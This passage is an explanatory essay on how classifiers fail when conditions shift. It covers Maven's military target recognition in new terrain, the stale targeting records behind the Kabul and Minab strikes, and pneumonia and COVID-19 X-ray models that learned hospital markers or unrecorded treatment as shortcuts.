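|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 70% |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, after the invasion of 2022 | 10–30% |
| Ukraine, after retraining | Higher, but with no figure given |

In the Philippines, people and objects stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the software failed in snow, did not recognise tanks, and could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the software companies retrain their algorithms on them. Detection scores slowly began to recover.

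More recent performance is hard to determine. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in January 2023, refers to "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no figure. The percentages in Manson's table of moves are for 2022 or earlier. Manson also found that Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. She reports that algorithms from a large military effort, begun in 2023, to photograph Chinese ships can sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but a drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera can disrupt the tracking. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that automatic target recognition on board experimental attack drones had not succeeded.

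### Why military training data are lopsided

Maven was trained on desert imagery because American drones were flying over Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia. An army may have vast amounts of overhead imagery but very little from angles it didn't need in its last war. Carmakers can get more pictures of pedestrians by sending out more cars, but nobody can get more pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles that way. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, calls algorithms "brittle" when they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, and traces the problem to training data with too much from one vantage point and too little from others.

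Even when a military films what developers need, the images may never reach them in usable form. The US Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission until the Maven team asked for the data. Years of drone footage sat in cupboards in a form that current systems couldn't use. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, but the military volunteers who first did the labelling were inconsistent and sometimes wrote expletives on the images.

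Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that classification rules routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining. Targeting also requires more specific labels than general analysis does. An analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank, but an officer choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

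The enemy also has an incentive to make old training data useless. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Armies modify their equipment too, and Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly go out of date, while American procurement rules tend to prevent changes to a model after it is approved.

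Developers increasingly fill gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. These can supply new angles and weather, but they can't show a modification that nobody has photographed or thought of. Pierson also expects foundation models to help, because these large models are trained on very broad data and need fewer labelled images for each new task.

### Input shift or missing variable?

The inputs clearly changed in all of these cases, through a new camera angle, jungle or snow. It is harder to tell whether the relation between images and their correct labels also changed. Nobody has published a comparison of labelled images that look alike in the old and new settings, and there may be few such images. Maven's recovery in Ukraine doesn't show whether the relation changed, because retraining on labelled local images can correct a relation shift as well as an input shift.

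New viewing angles and bad weather seem to be mainly input shifts, because the object is still visible in the picture. A person who knows missiles can label one seen from overhead without being told the place or time. More varied training images should therefore reduce the errors.

In the launcher example, a program that receives only the ratio of length to width faces a relation shift, and the missing variable is the camera angle. A ratio of five means "launcher" from one angle and "truck" from another. A program that receives the whole image can in principle work out the angle from the image. All the training images were taken from the same angle, so the program needed overhead images, and recording the angle separately would not have helped.

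Decoys are an exception. If a dummy launcher looks exactly like a real one, the same image can show either, and the proportion of dummies may change from one front to the next. More photographs wouldn't help tell them apart, but a heat sensor or a radio intercept might.

### Which failures can testers foresee?

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) treats such errors as a general feature of autonomous military systems. These systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data their developers used to build and test them. War makes each of these conditions hard to meet. A UNIDIR press release (2021) calls the resulting failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

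Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video in which an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software meant to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for a fault they know about. But if an infrared sensor mistook the heat of several radiators for a group of people, and no test had included radiators, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after shots were fired.

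Anyone who knew that the Air Force's program had learned from oblique views could have expected trouble with overhead ones, so "impossible to anticipate" is too strong for that case. A test exposed the problem. Testers can list angles, seasons and types of terrain in advance and try each one, although they can't predict how much performance will drop. The phrase fits the radiators better, since testers can only try the conditions that occur to them.

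### The network that learned the weather

Lecturers often illustrate this kind of failure with a much older story, in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly classified every photograph, including those held back from training, but failed on a new batch. Someone eventually noticed that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without were taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

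The tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects many versions of the story, which disagree about the decade, the army, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None of them leads back to a report of the experiment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much to spread the story. A 1992 article he wrote with Stuart Dreyfus calls it a legend, but his book of the same year omits that word, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks*.

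The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience at a conference. In a 2013 email, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had checked.

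In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project's preliminary studies describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the system may not have been able to make the famous mistake. Branwen suspects that Fredkin was responding to this work, which is plausible, but Fredkin didn't name the speaker.

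Even if the tank story were true, the weather would be a shortcut and not a missing variable, because it affects the picture itself. Branwen thinks a modern network is unlikely to fail in exactly this way. Developers now routinely brighten and darken training images at random, start from networks already trained on millions of varied photographs, and check which parts of an image drive the answer. Branwen also doubts that lopsided training data are a particularly serious problem in practice, and asks why people repeat a fiction if many real systems have failed for this reason. Maven in the Philippines is a better example than the tank story.

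### The case for continued use

Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic target recognition. Human analysts also miss things, and there are too few of them for the amount of video. During a live raid in Somalia, one of Maven's algorithms detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. In another case, an analyst spotted a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him, but when the team later tested Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than one second.

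Pierson would make machine detection the default and reserve manual scanning for cases that demand it. Errors do the least harm when the software only suggests where to look and a person then decides. In 2022, American staff using Maven passed as many as 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a single day. But ten false detections per square kilometre add up to 1,000 over an area of ten by ten kilometres. Missed objects are a worse problem for Pierson's plan, because if the software finds 30% of the tanks in a snowy landscape and nobody scans the rest of the image, the other 70% go unseen.

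How much error is tolerable also depends on the place. Manson reports that people expect the US military to accept more error in a war at sea than in a city, since at sea it could declare an area hostile and give civilian ships time to leave. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Livingstone all leave the final decision to strike to a human operator. This protects civilians only if the operator has time to look and some reason to doubt the machine. One American officer told Manson that he had agreed with Maven's detections in rapid succession.

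## The Kabul and Minab strikes: threat signs without civilian context

People often cite two American strikes in arguments about AI and civilian deaths. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, people watching drone video mistook an aid worker for a car bomber, and their missile killed ten civilians. In Minab, a city in southern Iran, US missiles hit a primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. There is no sign that a learned classifier made the identification in Kabul, and the reporting on Minab does not establish that one selected the school. The strikes are still relevant because in both cases the decision-makers lacked a fact about civilian life that changed the meaning of the evidence they had.

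### Kabul: ordinary errands read as a bomb plot

Three days before the Kabul strike, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians in an attack at the city's airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command (Centcom), said at a briefing that US forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly.

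On the morning of the 29th, the Americans were using as many as six Reaper drones to watch a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52, two men got out and collected a bag, and the Americans followed the car for the next eight hours. They watched men unload bags and jugs at one building and later load the boot with items that the strike cell, the team directing the attack, took for explosives. At 4:53 p.m., with the car parked in a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, the team fired a Hellfire missile, killing ten people, seven of them children.

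The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reviews the signs that counted against him. He drove a Corolla, the most common car in Afghanistan. The bag was a laptop bag from his boss, and the containers held water he was taking home because his supply there was erratic. The observers correctly identified a car, a bag and some heavy containers, but misjudged how unusual they were.

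To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a city has 10,000 drivers and one of them is carrying a bomb. He shows three signs: the car, the bag and the containers. If observers believe that each sign appears independently in 1% of innocent drivers, they will expect 10,000 × 0.01³, or 0.01, innocent drivers to show all three, and will conclude that a driver who does is almost certainly the bomber. But if each sign actually appears in 30% of innocent drivers, about 270 of them show all three, and the chance that any one driver with all three signs is the bomber is below 0.4%. The missing variable is how common the signs are in that city, which observers cannot learn by watching one car.

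Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official inquiry and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the bag stood out because the attackers at the airport on 26 August had used a computer bag. He said the main breakdown occurred in linking the intelligence to a particular house and car. The intelligence about a Corolla may have been sound, because according to The Intercept, Said told reporters that US forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been following. Part of the error therefore came before anyone interpreted a bag or a jug. The compound's role in the plot is also disputed. McKenzie was sure that ISIS-K used the compound, and militants fired rockets from there the next day, but Just Security cites later reporting that the military still did not know where the building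 in the plot actually was.

A classifier trained on footage of past car bombings could make the same mistake about Ahmadi. It would give each cue a fixed weight learned from many examples, whereas the strike cell gave weight to the bag because of a single attack three days earlier, and each suspicious interpretation made the next one easier. People, unlike such a classifier, can also ask what a building is. But the strike cell did not know that one of the car's stops was the office of Ahmadi's employer, although the US military had been in Kabul for 20 years and could have put the address on a list.

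McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had no time to develop a "pattern of life", meaning surveillance long enough to learn a person's routine. Such surveillance is one way to collect the missing context. A few more days of video might have shown Ahmadi making the same stops and carrying the same containers every day.

CIA analysts reportedly had indications that children were present, but they worked in a different place from the strike cell, which did not get the information in time.

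### Minab: how a school stayed on the target list

Existing information that didn't reach the right people played an even larger part in Minab. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October 2026, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg published the fullest reconstruction in September 2026, and The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times summarise it.

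The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images reviewed for the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the building as a military facility.

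The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, describes that database, MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never fed into the official one. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

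The planners' imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Newer images would have helped, but someone who asked whether the building was still military could probably have found the answer in the old ones.

CNN reported in July 2026 that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform marked old records as needing fresh verification, and that senior commanders disregarded them. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds that analysts had updated records on mobile and higher-threat targets first, which left fixed sites like the school largely unchecked. Two of CNN's three sources said the commanders had acted for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored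 warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

The age of a record is a useful input because older records are more likely to be out of date, and a planner who ignored age would trust them as much as new ones. If 1% of military sites changed to civilian use each year (an invented rate), about 10% of ten-year-old records would be wrong.

Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and officials told Bloomberg that staff then had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who prepare targets for attack), lawyers and commanders still reviewed the Minab site, and they remained highly confident throughout that it was military.

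Reviews that start from the same database entry are not independent. If all five groups accept the entry, the last is no more likely to find the mistake than the first. If the five reviews had been independent and each had missed one error in five, only about 3 errors in 10,000 would have passed all of them.

Two safeguards that could have used different information were weak. Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it looked at the Minab site before the strike. The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian-harm assessments there, says in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that staff knew the list was out of date, and that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped updates to it.

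### The death toll and the question of responsibility

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 people by name, according to the Associated Press: 123 children, all aged 13 or under, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. The group puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. News reports attribute several totals to Iranian state media, including 168 dead, at least 175 dead, and 168 children plus 14 teachers. Airwars' count is the easiest to check because it consists of named individuals.

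The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. Eight munitions experts told the Washington Post that video of the attack appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A preliminary Pentagon investigation reached the same conclusion in March, and Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawks hit the school itself. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. But in July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, in an interview quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

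### What Maven did in the Iran war

Maven's image recognition has performed poorly in unfamiliar terrain, but object recognition is only one part of the Maven Smart System that US forces used against Iran. The system also combines satellite images, surveillance and intelligence reports for commanders. According to the Washington Post, it suggested targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it.

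The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a conference that US forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to theiceman's *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now heads Centcom, said that AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans always made the final decision to shoot.

Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists.

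Maven's role in this strike is also uncertain. It may have proposed the school, ranked a target already on a list, or only displayed the old record. The school more likely came from an old list. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not been on one, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. The Post's sources gave different accounts of the intended target. One said that the building had been identified as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the area.

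### Human error, overreliance on AI, and Palantir's denial

Three explanations have been offered for the Minab strike, and the earliest is human error. In March, unnamed officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and that human error was probably the reason, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Albergotti (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which draws on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. He writes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site of the kind analysts list years ahead. By his account, people missed the changes in the satellite images and failed to enter public information about the school.

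The second explanation comes from the Pentagon investigation, as officials described it to Bloomberg. Investigators cited overreliance on AI, along with faulty intelligence and dated imagery. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

According to Hindustan Times, Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the accuracy of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake.

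All three can be true. Trusting software to do a check it was not built to do is both a human error and overreliance on AI. If Palantir's statement is accurate, the check never happened because the company considered it the military's job, while some military staff considered it Maven's. It is still disputed whether Palantir or the Pentagon gave those staff reason to expect Maven to do the check, and how many staff expected it.

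The speakers also have interests to protect; Palantir, for instance, has a product to sell. The officials who spoke in March did so early in the investigation, and the public knows the investigators' view only through unnamed sources. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, distrusts the debate about whether AI was at fault. She argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed with or without AI, and that the administration had scrapped the practices meant to catch such mistakes.

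After the strike, Palantir built tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it, according to a single unnamed source in Bloomberg's report. The new tools are not evidence that the old software malfunctioned, because Palantir may have added a check that its customers wrongly assumed they already had. How much the tools help depends on what they can search. A tool that searched only the main database would have found nothing to contradict the Minab entry, because the analyst's note was in another system. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps, a check that would not depend on military records.

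### A stale record is not a misfiring cue

The error in Minab was in the database before any software processed it. Somebody had classified the building correctly when it belonged to the base, but the classification then went out of date. Correcting the entry would have removed the school from the list. A learned classifier can instead mislabel a current image because the image contains a feature that went with military sites in the training data. Correcting the database would not stop such a classifier from mistaking schoolyards for parade grounds.

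The difference also affects whether more AI would have helped or hurt. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Under normal practice, he writes, reviewers who noticed something odd in the last day or two before a strike would have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did so here. Detecting changes between two images of the same place is easier than recognising an Iranian school, so his argument is plausible for new walls and a new entrance. The comparison would still need an old image from before 2015, because the school's wall would appear in images from both 2019 and 2026.

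Simpler methods could have worked as well. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and anyone with a reason to look could have done an internet search without a classifier.

### Would a recogniser carry threat signs from one war to another?

These strikes draw interest because of a wider worry that a program trained in one war could mark civilians as threats when an army uses it in another country, where the sights it learned to associate with danger are part of daily life. For example, it might flag a man with a rifle in a district where civilians carry rifles. The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others.

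| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| US forces use image recognition to look for targets | Supported by a Centcom official's statement about strikes in 2024 |
| The programs learn largely from earlier wars | Supported for early versions of Maven |
| They make more mistakes in new places | Supported by reported test results |
| They learn signs of threat, and not just kinds of object | Inference |
| The signs mean something else in the new country | Likely, and Kabul is an example with human observers |
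| Reviewers accept the wrong label | Supported by cases involving other kinds of label |
| Civilians die as a result | Possible, but neither Kabul nor Minab is an example |

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that the programs learn signs of threat. A program that labels objects as trucks may mislabel them, but it does not classify which trucks are dangerous. A person or a separate rule determines that. The publicly described categories in Maven's early versions were people, vehicles and types of building. A remark by Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, offers more support for the idea. After US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Airwars quoted her as saying, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats."

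Her words could describe a search for rocket launchers, which are dangerous almost anywhere, or a program that scores behaviour, such as loading a car or digging beside a road. The worry is strong only for the program that scores behaviour, because the meaning of those actions depends far more on the local setting.

Training a program to recognise threats would require labelled examples, and past strikes are an obvious source, but their labels can be wrong. After the Kabul strike, the military took the large fireball as a sign of explosives in the car and defended the strike for nearly three weeks. Later analysis found that the most likely cause of the fireball was a propane tank behind the car. Had journalists not investigated, the video might have stayed in the files as footage of a car bomber. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused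 half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. A classifier fitted to uncorrected labels would learn the observers' mistakes along with their knowledge, and it would score well on held-out examples that contain the same mistakes. There is no evidence from either strike to show whether any US system has learned from such labels.

Learned cues can also lead a program to miss a real threat. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a program trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one posed as a fir tree. The program detected none of them because its cues came from the way Marines normally look and move. The Marines changed the program's inputs, not the meaning of a familiar sight, so the test is stronger evidence that such programs are brittle than that they would mistake civilians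 for fighters.

There is better evidence that reviewers accept wrong labels. Crootof gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In her account, the ship's combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and the crew fired despite contradictory data, including the fact that a fighter is half the size of an airliner. In Minab, reviewers also trusted a wrong label, which came from a database. There is little reason to expect them to be more sceptical of a classifier's label, especially one with a high confidence score.

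The Kabul strike shows that signs of threat can lose their meaning in a new context, and that people can misread them without a classifier. A classifier trained on thousands of ordinary journeys in Kabul might have given a Corolla and a laptop bag hardly any weight. The relevant comparison is between the error rates of people, software and the two together in the same place, which can't be measured from a single strike.

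### What disclosure would settle

For Minab, the most useful documents are the investigation report and Maven's logs. They could show who first proposed the school as a target, whether Maven ranked it, and whether the warning about old intelligence was on the screen when commanders approved it. They could also show whether anyone requested a computer-vision check and whether Centcom vetted the target, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind it. If the logs showed that an image recogniser had labelled the building military from current pictures, Minab would be an example of a misleading visual cue as well as an outdated record.

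Assessing the wider worry would require different evidence. The military would have to disclose which categories its recognisers assign, which wars the training images came from, and who labelled them and on what grounds. The recognisers would also need external validation in a new country, on labelled images that include many civilians. To find out whether the signs had changed their meaning, testers would compare similar-looking scenes from the old and new countries and count how often those from each country turned out to be real threats.

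Those counts depend on reliable labels, which may be the hardest thing to get. After a strike, the people who could explain what they were doing are often dead, and investigators may have no access to the site. McKenzie said it was difficult to reach people on the ground in Afghanistan after the withdrawal. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, told The Intercept that there had probably been 350 to 400 such strikes in Pakistan alone for which the public has no documentary evidence.

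Even the Minab report may take a long time to appear. An investigator from outside Centcom submitted findings in April 2026. In July, CNN's sources said that the military had not ordered the standard final intelligence review, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other sources. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

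## Pneumonia models that learned hospital markings and unrecorded treatment

Hospitals record their patients' outcomes, so researchers can check a medical classifier far more thoroughly than outsiders can check a military one. Two pneumonia studies are standard examples of the problems such checks reveal. In one, neural networks that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays also detected which hospital had taken the image. In the other, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die because its inputs did not include how intensively doctors had treated them. Both models did well on held-out records from their own hospitals, but they need different repairs.

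### X-rays from three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image-recognition network to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested it on patients whose X-rays were not used in training. None of the training X-rays came from Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports.

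| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop in performance.

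The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 on pooled data to 0.815 in Indiana, but the pooled score is the unusual one. The same network scored 0.733 within NIH alone and 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. It therefore ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it ranked patients within either hospital it had learned from.

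### How the hospital became a shortcut

Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports also labeled an X-ray as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

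In the pooled data, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of those without it did. A ranking that puts every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ignores the lungs entirely, then has an AUC of about

(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried this ranking and measured 0.861.

To exploit the difference, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image, and one trained to do so was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because many other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

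The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. On pooled data from these two hospitals, a model should therefore give the same faint lung shadow a much higher score if the image comes from Mount Sinai. That adjustment becomes an error at a third hospital whose scanner produces images like Mount Sinai's but whose patients are mostly healthy.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia stayed at 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. In the table, the AUC from the hospital alone is calculated from the disease rates, and the other two AUCs were measured.

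| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | AUC on new X-rays from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals. This is strong evidence because the researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves. The drop in performance in Indiana is less certain because it again depends on 39 cases, and the margins of error for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

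The problem can also arise when a model is trained at a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different makers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A network distinguished the two departments perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference between the images only when they looked through them afterwards.

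### COVID-19 models trained on two sources

COVID-19 classifiers showed a more extreme version of this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, assembled training data the way several other teams had. The 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and the negative ones came from NIH's collection of about 112,000, so every difference between the two sources coincided perfectly with the label. Networks trained on this data lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

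A relation shift could also have caused this loss. Doctors publish X-rays that show a disease clearly, whereas the Valencia patients were labelled positive because of a laboratory test, so some may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained after this change, and also when they used simpler networks.

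They then edited the X-rays, which gives more direct evidence than a drop in AUC. When they swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

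Networks trained on the Valencia data, where both groups came from one region, also performed worse on data from elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports shortcuts from sharpness and contrast in a widely used pooled dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals, including one from Valencia. The findings are compatible, since images in a dataset can be equally sharp and still differ in markers or posture.

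DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external validation can miss a shortcut. If patients with COVID-19 are more often men in both the training data and the external test data, a network that recognises a patient's sex will gain accuracy on both without detecting the disease. These models probably did little practical harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

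### Do current imaging models still encode the hospital?

Newer networks can still recognise where a picture came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish, and converted them to the same format and size. They cropped the pictures to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where most markers are. The best network still named the right collection 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was 99.0% with everything but the heart and lungs removed, and 88.6% with only line drawings of the organs' outlines.

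Some of these differences may come from the patients rather than the machines, since people in different places differ in age, build and health. A diagnostic network can use either kind of difference as a shortcut. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports similarly strong signatures in the same four collections and links them to worse performance on outside data.

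Dack and Dai trained their networks specifically to recognise an image's source. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad range of images, and fit a small classifier to its internal features. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) examined 18 public models released between 2020 and 2026 and measured how far any two agreed on which images most resemble a given one. On chest X-rays, that agreement depended more on the collection an image came from and the view it showed than on the medical findings. This is indirect evidence that the features reflect an image's source. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) describes a more direct test on models for tissue slides, predicting the medical centre from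 their features. It concludes that the models are not robust to differences between centres.

Newer networks can still identify where an image came from, and foundation models seem to retain some of that information. Whether a diagnostic classifier uses it depends on whether the hospital was correlated with the disease in the training data. Researchers can find out by editing the images, or by varying the disease rates as Zech and colleagues did.

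### Asthma as a sign of low risk

The asthma case involves unrecorded treatment rather than hospital markings. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) revisit a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and also safer for people who don't need a hospital bed. The dataset they reanalysed covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died. Its 46 inputs include age, medical history, laboratory tests and X-ray findings, but nothing about treatment.

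One of the project's programs produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. They explained that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

In a later abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana reports that the doctors said this was "probably" what happened. He adds that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The explanation is therefore an informed inference. The model's inputs didn't include treatment, so nobody could check the explanation by refitting the model with treatment included.

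The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. But the team judged the networks too risky for a clinical trial. It knew several ways to correct for asthma, but it couldn't inspect the networks for similar mistakes, such as treating pregnant women as low-risk when they do well because they also get prompt care. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma rule too, but as a single number that the team could change.

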